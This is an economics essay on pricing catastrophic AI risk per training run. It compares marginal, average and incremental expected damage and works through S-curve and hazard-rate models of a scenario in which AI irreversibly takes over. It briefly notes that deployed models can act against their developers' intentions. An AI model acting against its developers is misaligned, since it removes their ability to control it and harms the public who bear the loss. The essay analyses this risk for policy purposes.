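# Marginal and Average Catastrophic Risk per Unit of AI Compute or Capability

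## What a charge on AI risk is meant to measure

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and get no compensation, such as the harm from factory smoke. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for it in 1920, is a charge equal to that cost. Whoever decides on the activity then has to weigh the harm along with expenses such as fuel and wages. Advanced AI may produce an unusual externality because developing it may carry some chance of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of an AI system or someone using one to make a biological weapon. Most of the loss would fall on people who neither built the system nor profited from it.

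Suppose a regulator accepts this and decides to charge for the risk. If a company gives notice of its next large training run, how much should the regulator charge?

Multiplying the computing a company plans to use by the average expected damage per unit can misstate the expected damage the company would add by a factor of ten or a hundred, in either direction. The average is the total expected damage from AI development divided by all the computing involved.

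### The quantities involved

A training run is one continuous effort to produce or substantially improve an AI model. Runs consume compute, the arithmetic operations involved in training or using a model (the word can also mean the chips that perform them). A run yields capability, which is what the finished model can do. Researchers summarise capability on various scales, but the units are partly a matter of choice, so "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached so far.

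Expected damage is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss if it happens. If a run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, and the regulator puts the loss at $100 trillion, the run adds $10 billion of expected damage. Estimating the loss is a large question of its own, but a regulator who has settled it still doesn't know what to charge for a particular run.

One reason to charge companies for the probability of harm, rather than rely on courts to make them pay afterward, is the "judgment-proof problem" described in a Lawfare article. A firm cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The article proposes making the frontier AI firms jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot cover. This would make more money available for damages, but the firms' combined assets are also finite, and a bad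 enough catastrophe might leave no court to hear the case.

Charging in advance is difficult because people disagree about the probability of harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that corrective taxes fall short of the best achievable outcome when developers hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. "Expected damage" therefore has to mean the regulator's estimate, which a developer may sincerely dispute.

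### Why the charge follows the next run

The best corrective tax on an activity equals its marginal external damage. Even economists who oppose taxing AI accept this rule, and Albrecht (2026) states it in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Marginal cost here means the expected damage that one more small unit of the activity adds. A frontier training run isn't a small unit, because the developer either goes ahead with the whole run or doesn't. The matching quantity for a whole run is its incremental cost, which is the expected damage with the run minus the expected damage without it.

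The rule exists because a tax can only change decisions that people have not yet made. Damage from earlier runs and existing risk stay the same whatever the developer chooses now.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose ten training runs use equal amounts of compute and a catastrophe would again cause a loss of $100 trillion. Each of the first nine runs adds one chance in a million of catastrophe, or $100 million of expected damage. Better methods bring the tenth to a new, more dangerous level of capability, and it adds one chance in 10,000, or $10 billion.

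A regulator looking only at the record before the tenth run would use the backward average, which is the expected damage from past runs divided by the compute they used. That comes to $100 million a run, a hundredth of what the tenth run should be charged. A regulator who foresaw all ten runs might use the forward average, which divides the expected damage over the whole planned period by the compute planned for it. That comes to $1.09 billion a run, which is about nine times too low for the tenth run and about eleven times too high for each of the others.

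Both errors do harm. Suppose the tenth run is worth $4 billion to its developer and nothing to anyone else. At a charge of $1.09 billion the developer goes ahead, and society is $6 billion worse off in expectation. The same charge would stop a safer run worth $500 million to its developer, although that run would do only $100 million of expected damage. If all ten runs did go ahead, the flat charge would raise $10.9 billion, exactly the total expected damage, even though it would be too low for the tenth run and too high for the other nine.

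Albrecht objects that the correct tax on compute may be negative. Firms learn from one another's training, cheaper chips help later buyers, and a general-purpose technology leads to inventions that its makers never get paid for, so perhaps governments should subsidise compute. Albrecht doubts that anyone could design the subsidy well, and distrusts externality arguments in general because people can assert whatever externality suits them. That is a fair warning about evidence, but spillover benefits and catastrophic risk can coexist, and the right charge on a given run depends on the difference between them. For routine computing, the benefits may well be larger. For a run that reaches a dangerous new level, even a small added probability of an enormous loss could far outweigh them. If so, the right charge is negative for some uses of compute and positive for others, so a flat rate cannot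 be right for both.

### Why the average works for carbon

Much of the intuition behind a flat charge comes from carbon taxes, where a flat charge is close to right. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does nearly the same damage whether it comes from a power station or a car. Each emitter also adds only a tiny share of the total. Damage per tonne changes as the gas builds up, but so slowly that it is nearly constant within a year. A regulator can therefore estimate the damage from a billion tonnes and divide by a billion to get roughly the damage from one more tonne.

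For many ordinary externalities, the harm per unit varies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of the harms that AI taxes might address, gives the example of data centres that use water for cooling. A gallon drawn in a dry region does more harm than one drawn where water is plentiful, so a uniform tax per gallon charges some sites too little and others too much. A regulator can fix this by looking up local conditions and varying the rate. Training runs also vary in how much danger they add, but the regulator cannot look this up because the model does not exist yet.

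### A tax on training data, and an objection to it

One early proposal for taxing AI on grounds of catastrophic risk, which its drafters wrote for a hackathon on slowing down AI development, shows how naturally people reach for the carbon model. It would charge developers according to the number of adjustable parameters in a model and the number of bytes of data they train it on. In its simplest version the fee is

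fee = rate × parameters × bytes of data − allowance,

with nothing to pay if the result is below zero. The allowance exempts small projects. A developer who trains an existing model further pays the fee for the finished model minus the fee for the model at the start, so that cutting one long run into many short ones saves nothing.

The drafters set the rate by working backwards from a target. They supposed that the charge on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text (their figures for ChatGPT) should be $1 billion. With no allowance, the rate is then about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte. The charge on a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents, so the formula spares narrow medical software, which was one of its purposes.

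A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes compute roughly proportional to parameters times data, so above the allowance this is close to a flat tax per unit of compute. The drafters chose a billion dollars because they thought it would discourage large models, and did not derive it from an estimate of the damage that such a model adds.

James Lester, replying to the proposal online, saw a "crucial disanalogy" between AI and carbon. A thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, so it makes sense for them to pay a thousand times as much. Lester argued that the first company to train an AI model at a new level of capability imposes a large risk on the world because it moves the frontier, and that companies that later build something similar or weaker impose less. Once a stronger generation is out, charging a company a billion dollars to train a model of the previous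 generation would barely affect catastrophic risk.

The formula gives credit for earlier training of the same model, which is a sort of incremental reasoning, but it does not adjust for what other developers have already built. The first developer and the tenth imitator therefore each owe $1 billion.

Lester sketched an alternative: a legal threshold that moves with the state of the art, at perhaps 30 percent of the leading model's parameter count, and a levy that grows with the distance above it. Lester also acknowledged that the objection assumes risk depends mainly on a model's size relative to the best existing one, and said that further thought might change that view. The assumption may not hold in every case. If the danger is that criminals get hold of a capable model, a second developer with weak security adds a good deal of risk without moving the frontier. How to share out the risk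 when several developers are at the same level is a separate problem. Neither issue changes the central point that two training runs with identical compute can add very different amounts of catastrophic risk, partly because of the order in which they happen.

A flat rate on compute also becomes less effective over time. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 commentary on tax policy, note that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient. They raise this as a revenue problem. It is also a problem for a corrective tax, because a developer could reach the same dangerous capability a year later and pay a fraction of the charge.

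### What existing proposals would price

Proposals to tax AI multiplied in 2026, and nearly all of them have aims other than pricing risk. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the compute tax back to 2017, when Bill Gates suggested taxing robots to replace the revenue lost from taxes on workers' wages. Most current US bills have a similar purpose. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, that would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act puts a price on "computational processing" and, as Leahey (2026) points out, defines one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data, which has no evident connection to danger. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax, payable in shares, to give the public a stake in the largest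 AI companies. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published in October, has the longest list of AI taxes, including data-centre water fees, robotaxi taxes and a wealth tax. None of its 34 entries is a charge on catastrophic risk or on individual training runs. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) has a section on AI's negative externalities, and the options there are taxes on replacing workers, on tokens and on energy. These two surveys and Faivre and Cen's include no enacted or proposed tax that prices catastrophic risk for each training run. Because they cover taxes, they might omit a licence fee inside a safety bill.

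The most careful economic work on taxing AI has mostly left out charges for catastrophic risk. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study taxes as a source of revenue. Their first footnote excludes taxes that would make developers bear the costs of AI's harms, including existential risk. They therefore treat compute as productive capital, which they argue governments should mostly avoid taxing while humans remain the main consumers, and they advise exempting AI development from any compute tax. A charge on catastrophic risk would instead fall on development first.

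Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk in their list of eight potential externalities. They also count fear of a catastrophe and precautions against it as costs, even if no catastrophe occurs. They describe capability, probability and expected harm as "inherently speculative" and say rare events are hard to quantify in advance. For the risks of large models, they suggest windfall taxes, which take a share of unusually high profits. They acknowledge that such taxes do not price particular harms at the margin; a company with a dangerous model and no profits would pay nothing.

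The closest proposal to a per-run charge is in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was new. Responding to a suggestion to tax each call that a program makes to a language model, Mowshowitz objected that the tax would fall on everyday use, where the risk per call is low, and would push developers to train the most powerful model possible so that each taxed call did more. Mowshowitz argued for taxing training runs instead, at a rate that rises faster than in proportion to model size, compute and data. Mowshowitz drops the flat rate for the right reason, which is that the largest runs pose the greatest danger. The post does not specify how much faster the rate should rise, or derive any figure from expected damage.

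## Why average and marginal cost diverge

Whether the next unit of compute does more or less damage than the average unit depends on how the probability of a catastrophe grows as compute accumulates. Let C be the total compute that developers have used so far, P(C) the probability that a catastrophe has happened by the time the total reaches C, and L the loss if it happens. The expected damage up to that point is L·P(C). Spreading it evenly over the compute gives

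backward average = L·P(C) / C.

The marginal cost depends on how steeply P is climbing at C. Writing P′(C) for that slope,

marginal cost = L·P′(C).

Dividing the marginal cost by the backward average removes L:

marginal cost / backward average = C·P′(C) / P(C).

The right-hand side is the risk elasticity, the percentage rise in the probability of catastrophe for a one percent rise in compute. One percent more compute is C/100 units, which adds about P′(C)·C/100 to the probability, and dividing by P(C) turns that into a percentage. At an elasticity of 1, average and marginal cost are equal. At an elasticity of 3, the next unit adds three times as much expected damage as the average unit so far. A regulator can calculate this ratio without deciding how bad a catastrophe would be.

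The forward average is L·P(T)/T, where T is the total compute that developers plan to use over the whole period. It is the same for every unit in the plan.

### Straight lines, power laws and car crashes

If the probability is P = aC, where a is a constant, then every unit adds a, the average is also a, and the ratio of marginal to average is 1 everywhere. Carbon dioxide comes close to this within any one year.

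Suppose catastrophic risk follows a power law in compute, P = aCᵏ. Marginal risk is then kaCᵏ⁻¹ and average risk per unit is aCᵏ⁻¹, so the ratio of marginal to average risk equals k at every level of compute. The next unit adds three times as much risk as the average unit so far if k = 3, and half as much if k = ½.

Economists who study road accidents have used this arithmetic for decades, and their work suggests where an exponent might come from. In *Externalities in Public Facility Use*, Vickrey (1970) argued that motorists should face the marginal cost of accidents, because the average cost has no bearing on whether one more trip is worthwhile. When two cars collide, the crash would usually not have happened if either had stayed at home. The marginal cost of each trip is therefore the damage to both cars, which is twice the average cost, the damage to one. Vickrey also reached an exponent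 of 2 by counting encounters, because the number of times that oncoming cars pass each other on an undivided road rises with the square of the traffic.

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2003), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, suppose that 30 percent of the accidents a driver causes involve one car and 70 percent involve two, with damage D to each car. The marginal cost per accident is 0.3 × D + 0.7 × 2D = 1.7D, against an average of D, so the elasticity is 1.7. They also allow for accidents that require three vehicles in the same place, whose total cost rises with the cube of traffic. By the same logic, the probability of a catastrophe that required three independent failures, each with a probability proportional to compute, would rise with the cube of compute while those probabilities stayed small.

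Edlin and Karaca-Mandic also explain why liability law does not fix the problem. A court that divides the cost of a crash among the drivers charges them 100 percent of it in total, so on average each driver pays the average cost. But if each of two drivers was a necessary cause of the crash, their marginal costs add up to 200 percent. To give both drivers the right incentive about how much to drive, someone would have to collect the extra 100 percent and keep it.

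Elasticities measured on real roads vary more than these models imply. In Vickrey's figures for California freeways in 1960–62, the marginal accident rate was about 50 percent above the average overall, but on four-lane freeways the ratio of marginal to average ran from below zero in one class of lightly used segments to about 2 in a busy class. *Marginal External Accident Costs in Switzerland* reports an elasticity between 0.4 and 0.8, meaning that 10 percent more traffic goes with about 4 to 8 percent more accidents, so marginal cost is below average cost. One likely reason is that crowded roads slow everyone down. *A framework for assessing the marginal external accident cost of road use*, which uses monthly data from every province of Norway, therefore lets the elasticity vary with traffic volume relative to road capacity.

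(Transport economists sometimes use "risk elasticity" for the percentage change in accidents per kilometre driven, as the Institute of Transport Economics (2011) does. That number is one less than the elasticity here, so a negative value there means a value below 1 here.)

When an elasticity changes, the right charge can change a lot. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic estimated that one more typical driver in California raised other people's insurance premiums by about $2,231 a year in total. Their estimate for Montana, which has far less traffic, was indistinguishable from zero. A single national rate would be badly wrong in at least one of those states. This shows that an elasticity can fall on either side of 1 and can change as the activity grows, though none of it is evidence about AI.

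### An S-shaped curve

A power law with an exponent above 1 cannot continue forever, because no probability exceeds 1. A simple curve that begins like a power law and then levels off is

P(C) = 1 / (1 + (C*/C)ᵇ).

Here C* is the amount of compute at which the probability reaches one half, and b governs how abruptly it rises. The slope is easiest to find through the odds, which are the probability of a catastrophe divided by the probability of none. For this curve the odds are

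P / (1 − P) = (C/C*)ᵇ.

Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating gives P′ / [P(1 − P)] = b/C, and therefore

P′(C) = b·P(1 − P) / C.

Multiplying by C/P gives the elasticity, b(1 − P). This is close to b when P is small, as it would be for a power law, and shrinks toward zero as P approaches 1.

In an invented example, b = 3, C* = 100 units and the planned total is 1,000 units. The table gives the probability at three points along the way, then the marginal cost and the two averages per unit of compute, as fractions of L.

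| Compute used so far | Probability P(C) | Marginal cost | Backward average | Forward average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 80 | 0.34 | 0.0084 | 0.0042 | 0.001 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.00005 | 0.0020 | 0.001 |

The backward average understates the risk of the next small unit by a factor of three at 10 units and a factor of two at 80. It is correct at about 126 units, and by 500 it is 42 times too high. The average is too low while the curve is climbing because it includes the earlier, safer compute, and too high once the curve has flattened because it still includes the dangerous stretch. Since the elasticity b(1 − P) never exceeds b, which is 3 in this example, the average can never be more than three times too low, but there is no limit on how far it can be too high.

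The forward average errs in a different order: it is about 3 times too high at 10 units, 8 times too low at 80 and 21 times too high at 500. It equals the marginal cost only twice, at about 18 and 224 units. About 91 percent of the total probability of catastrophe builds up between those points, over roughly a fifth of the planned compute, and a regulator using the forward average would charge too little throughout that range.

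The forward average also depends on the total compute the regulator plans for. If that total were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the forward average would fall to 0.0001, because nearly the same probability would be spread over ten times as much compute. At 80 units, it would then understate the risk of the 81st unit by a factor of 84, although that risk would not have changed. This is awkward for a tax rate, since anyone who wants a lower rate can argue for a larger planned total.

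The ratios in the example don't depend on its ending in near-certain catastrophe, which most people don't expect. If the probability levels off at 5 percent instead, every probability in the table shrinks to a twentieth of its value, as do the marginal cost and both averages, so the errors don't change.

The ceiling affects how to read the flat end of the curve. If the probability levels off at 5 percent, a low marginal cost at 500 units mostly means that the dangerous stretch is over. If it levels off near 100 percent, the marginal cost is low because, judging from the start, a catastrophe would almost certainly have happened by then. A regulator who reached 500 units without a catastrophe would have to recalculate the risk, and hazard rates are better suited to that.

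### Why a whole run needs the incremental cost

For a frontier run that uses R units, the incremental cost is the difference between two points on the curve:

incremental cost = L·[P(C + R) − P(C)].

Suppose developers have used 10 units and the next run would use 10 more. The probability rises from 0.0010 to 0.0079, so the run adds 0.0069 of L. Multiplying the slope at 10 by the size of the run gives 0.0030, less than half as much. The slope roughly quadruples during the run, so a regulator who measures it only at the start misses the increase.

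A regulator using the backward average would do worse, charging 0.0010 of L, about a seventh of the right amount. So the limit of three on how far the backward average can be too low holds only for small additions. Under a power law with exponent k, a run that multiplies cumulative compute by m adds (mᵏ − 1) times the risk accumulated so far, but a charge at the backward average covers only (m − 1) times that risk. When k is 3 and compute doubles, those multiples are 7 and 1.

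The forward average comes closest here, giving 0.0100 for the run, which is 44 percent too high. It does so because the run happens to straddle 18 units, the level at which the forward average and the marginal cost coincide.

Higher up the curve, the slope instead overstates the increase in risk. For a run that goes from 80 to 200 units, the slope at 80 implies that the probability of catastrophe rises by 1.01, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The actual increase is 0.55.

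The same problem arises in evaluating large public projects. *Benefit–cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects* (Dietz and Hepburn, 2013) found that analysts can plausibly make large errors, including qualitative ones, when they apply methods designed for small changes to something big, such as a hydropower dam in a small economy or a global target for carbon emissions. A frontier run is also non-marginal if it is big enough to change the slope by the time it ends.

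A corrective tax need not have a constant rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, point out that when harm is not proportional to the activity, the tax schedule can be non-proportional too, and that under uncertainty it should equal the expected harm. Here the schedule is L·P(C), and the tax on a run is the schedule's value at the run's end point minus its value at the starting point.

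Charges set this way add up to the total expected damage from all runs, and a developer can't change the bill by splitting a run. A developer who trains from 10 to 20 units pays 0.0069 of L, whether in a single run or in two runs split at 15. If the regulator instead multiplied each run's size by the slope at its start, the charge would be 0.0030 of L for the single run and about 0.0048 for the pair. Developers would then have a reason to combine their training into the largest runs they could manage, at least on the rising part of the curve.

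The subtraction compares a world that stops at 20 units with one that stops at 10. It excludes later runs, which are charged separately. If another developer would have trained a similar model anyway, the comparison and the question of who should pay both change.

### When an average is good enough

Average cost is a good estimate of marginal cost when each unit of compute adds nearly the same amount of harm. Some of AI's harms may fit this pattern. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) observes that every arithmetic operation needs power and cooling, so doubling the number of operations on the same hardware should roughly double the burden. A flat rate per operation suits these harms reasonably well, apart from regional differences.

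If a run is small relative to the compute that came before it, marginal cost barely changes during the run, so marginal cost times the size of the run is a good estimate of the incremental cost. For a power law with exponent k, this estimate is too low by a fraction of roughly (k − 1)/2 × R/C, where R is the run's compute and C is the cumulative compute before it. With an exponent of 3, the incremental cost of a run that adds 10 percent to cumulative compute is about 10 percent higher than the estimate, which is a tolerable error given how uncertain everything else is. With the same exponent, the incremental cost of a run that doubles cumulative compute is more than twice the estimate.

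However, an average taken over the wrong range is misleading even for a small run. For a run of one unit at C = 80, the slope is easy to use, but the forward average is still 8 times too low.

The last condition is that the probability must stay well below 100 percent. Even if every unit of compute carried the same independent chance of disaster, the curve would flatten, because a catastrophe that has happened cannot happen again. When the overall probability reached 10 percent, the backward average would be about 5 percent above the marginal risk, which hardly matters. At 50 percent, it would be 44 percent above.

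A regulator can always quote a run's incremental cost per unit. For the run from 10 to 20 units, this is 0.00069 of L, averaged over the compute the run uses. An average can mislead when it includes compute outside that range, whether from years of earlier, safer training or from a long plan that is mostly not yet carried out.

### Two doubtful assumptions

The example assumes an S-curve, which has simple algebra and a plausible shape, but no data support the values b = 3 or C* = 100. It is a separate problem to determine what shape to expect when nobody knows where the threshold lies, and what the evidence shows about how steep the curve is.

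Published models of AI risk also have to assume how danger changes as capability grows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) covers the stretch of development from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts, and takes several of its inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the danger per unit of capability grows exponentially to nine times its starting level, so three quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the second half of the stretch. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also places three quarters of the danger in the second half.

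With this ninefold rise, the average danger per unit of capability over the whole stretch is about 3.6 times its starting level. A charge set at that average would be about 3.6 times the correct charge for the first small advance and about 40% of the correct charge for the last. These errors are smaller than those in the S-curve example because the assumed rise is gentler and the model has no long flat tail to lower the average.

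The other doubtful assumption is that danger depends on total cumulative compute. A thousand small runs can use as much compute as one enormous run, but they may add no catastrophic risk if they train medical image classifiers. Similarly, the Institute of Transport Economics found that the harm from a kilometre driven depends on the vehicle. Heavy vehicles probably impose a large accident cost on others, while the cost from private cars is small and perhaps even negative. Some compute may even make the world safer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, part of the frontier companies' compute counts toward C but goes to safety research, which builds up knowledge that scales down later danger.

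Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and danger. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders had assumed, and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms.

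backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply there by Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Even so, a regulator who watched only the number of operations would have misjudged several of these models.

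In the S-curve example, better algorithms lower the midpoint, C*. If C* falls from 100 units to 50, the same increase in compute, from 10 to 20 units, adds 0.052 to the probability of catastrophe instead of 0.0069, about seven and a half times as much.

Pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It improves on counting operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do.

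The choice of measure affects an average or a slope more than it affects the incremental cost, because averages and slopes are expressed per unit of compute or capability, while the incremental cost is a difference between two probabilities. If a run raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.0010 to 0.0079, it adds 0.0069 whether the regulator measures progress by operations, test scores or pretraining loss. The regulator still has to estimate those two probabilities, and a poor measure of progress makes that harder.

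## Counting the risk of a run with hazard rates

Suppose a regulator in the S-curve example reaches 500 units of compute without a catastrophe. The chance that the next unit causes one is then P′(C) / (1 − P(C)), or about 0.006, which is 126 times the figure calculated from the start. If the curve levels off at 5 percent instead, dividing by 1 − P(C) barely changes the result, because 1 − P(C) is still about 0.95.

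A hazard rate is the slope of a probability curve divided by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet. Researchers usually measure it over time, as the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has occurred so far.

### Why hazards add

Suppose each of two months carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chances of survival multiply, so the chance of getting through both months is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent. Adding the two monthly risks would give 20 percent, which is too high because the second month's risk applies only if the world gets through the first.

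The same multiplication works for intervals as short as one likes. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of getting through a short interval dt is 1 − λ·dt, which is very nearly exp(−λ·dt). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. So the chance of getting through a long period is exp(−H), where the cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over the period, and

probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−H).

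A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = ln 4, or 1.386. Unlike a probability, H and the hazard rate have no upper limit. A rate of 1.2 a month means roughly a 4 percent chance each day and a 70 percent chance over a month.

For a regulator, the advantage is bookkeeping. Dangers from different sources, months or models go into one sum, and the conversion to a probability happens once, at the end. Let H₀ be the cumulative hazard from today onward without a particular run, and ΔH the hazard that the run adds. Then

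incremental cost = L · exp(−H₀) · [1 − exp(−ΔH)].

The middle factor is the chance that nothing else causes a catastrophe over the same period. When both hazards are small, the added probability nearly equals the added hazard, and the formula reduces to L·ΔH.

### Danger from having a model, and from building one

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a state from the risk of taking a step. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since the chance of one grows with every year of waiting. The first test of a new kind of device is a step risk, and the danger is the same whether the test happens this year or next. Some writers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, call the second kind transition risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom disfavoured fast progress in computer hardware largely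 because he thought the state risks of life before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it.

The economist Li Gan builds both kinds into the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · exp(−S).

F is the capability of the frontier, on an index that runs from 0 for automated coding to 1 for outperforming top human experts.

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. A deployed model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs.

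The term k(F) is the step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying it by the speed of progress, dF/dt, converts it to a danger per month so that it can be added to the other terms.

S is safety knowledge, meaning research on making AI models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding how they work inside, and testing them. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so that adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both kinds of hazard. The basic version of Gan's model makes the generous assumption that knowledge gained on today's AI models protects fully against future ones. Gan also tries a version in which half the knowledge is lost over the climb from 0 to 1.

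If S is held fixed, doubling the speed of progress doubles step hazard per month but halves the number of months, so total step hazard stays the same. It also halves the time that the frontier spends at each level of capability, which halves total state hazard. Faster progress would therefore always be safer if S were fixed. But S grows with time, which can reverse this conclusion.

### A full-speed scenario

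To put numbers into the formula, Gan starts from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for slowing AI development. In the example, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The writers say they are "highly uncertain" about how fast this stage would go and how hard it is to align AI systems, and they give the figures "for the sake of example".

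Besides assuming that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the upper half of the capability index, Gan assumes that the hazard on the full-speed path is half state hazard and half step hazard. Gan also assumes that the leading lab's compute doubles every six months, with half of it going to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and that the lab's models speed up its research so that by the end the same compute produces capability ten times as fast.

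Together, these assumptions make progress slow for a year and then very fast. The frontier reaches the halfway point of the index at month 15.1 and covers the rest in under three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, even after accounting for the safety knowledge gained in that time. Without that knowledge, it would end at 5.6 a month.

Three quarters of the cumulative hazard therefore falls in the last three months. The chance of a catastrophe by month 15.1 is 29 percent. If none has happened by then, the chance over the remaining three months is 65 percent. The hazards for the two periods, 0.347 and 1.040, add up to the total of 1.386 apart from rounding, but the two probabilities don't add up to the total probability of 75 percent.

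Gan derives the growth rate of S from another figure in the AI Futures Project's example. The project estimates that the 75 percent could fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represents this regime as an initial 12-month pause during which safety research continues. To reach 40 percent, each month of that research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive such research is.

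### What one run adds

Suppose a run finishes at month 15.1 of the scenario, with no catastrophe so far, and lifts the frontier from 0.5 to 0.6 in a single jump. Suppose also that the new model stays in use for three months, that nobody else would have reached 0.6 in that time, and that safety research continues at its usual rate. Gan does not work through this case, but the parameters are enough to do so.

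The jump to the new model has a step hazard of 0.067, which arises once, when the model is created. The extra state hazard depends on how long people use the model. The old model's hazard was 0.053 a month and the new one's starts at 0.0955. Since the old model would have been running anyway, the run adds only the difference, which is 0.042 a month at first. Safety research shrinks this difference each month. The accumulated extra hazard passes the step hazard after about seven weeks and reaches 0.112 after three months. If the new model stayed in use indefinitely and safety research never stopped, the total would approach 0.49, more than seven times the step hazard.

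Over the three months, the run adds about 0.18 to the cumulative hazard of 0.141 that the old model alone would have contributed. This lowers the chance of getting through those months without a catastrophe from 87 percent to 73 percent, so the run adds 0.14 of L to the expected loss.

A planner at month 0 would use a lower number. At that point the world has a 71 percent chance of reaching month 15.1, so the run adds only 0.10 of L to the expected damage of the whole plan. This is consistent with a regulator charging 0.14 of L on the day of the run, because as of month 0 the regulator has a 71 percent chance of collecting the charge. Charging 0.10 of L on the day would discount for a danger the world has already survived.

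A jump of the same size at the start, from 0 to 0.1, would add 0.029 of step hazard and, over three months, 0.017 of state hazard. That is about a quarter of what the later run adds. State hazard accounts for most of the difference because it depends on how capable the model in use already is.

These sums leave out any effect on later runs. Better models speed up research, so a run today can bring every later advance forward. The step hazard of those advances would have come anyway, but now it comes before safety researchers have had as much time to prepare. Two quantities decide the result. Let A be the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, m the monthly growth in safety knowledge, and w the state hazard per month of the model now in use. If a run brings the whole remaining schedule forward by a month, it costs a month of research that would have reduced A, which adds about m·A. It also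 removes a month spent with the present model, which saves w. So

hazard added per month brought forward = m·A − w.

Gan derives this as the value of a month's delay and credits an earlier version to Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). For small changes, speeding up has an equal and opposite effect to delay. With m = 0.086, Gan's parameters give the following values along the full-speed path.

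| Month | Capability | Added by lost safety research | Saved by leaving the present model sooner | Net hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15.1 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

At the start, the model in use is nearly harmless and almost all the danger is still to come, so safety research is worth far more than speed. This reverses at month 15.9, and by month 17 the model in use is itself so dangerous that getting past it quickly matters more.

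### The case for speed

The bottom row of the table is an example of a general argument about technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a hazard rate that depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation passes through every level of technology once, so cumulative hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress lowers cumulative hazard by shortening the time spent at each level, though it may raise the hazard this year by bringing a riskier level forward.

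They answer the objection that technology may keep getting more dangerous by pointing out that a catastrophe would then be certain however fast or slowly it advanced. A permanent halt at today's level would also end in disaster, because a constant hazard above zero adds up without limit. If a shock returned the world to 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower, humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

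The gains from speed can be modest. In one simulation, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap forward raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

The result assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology, but protective policies and tools improve only with calendar time, reducing the hazard by a factor of 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^(1/2), cumulative hazard levels off at 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If technology grows faster, like (1 + t)^(3/2), cumulative hazard grows without bound and the chance of survival is zero.

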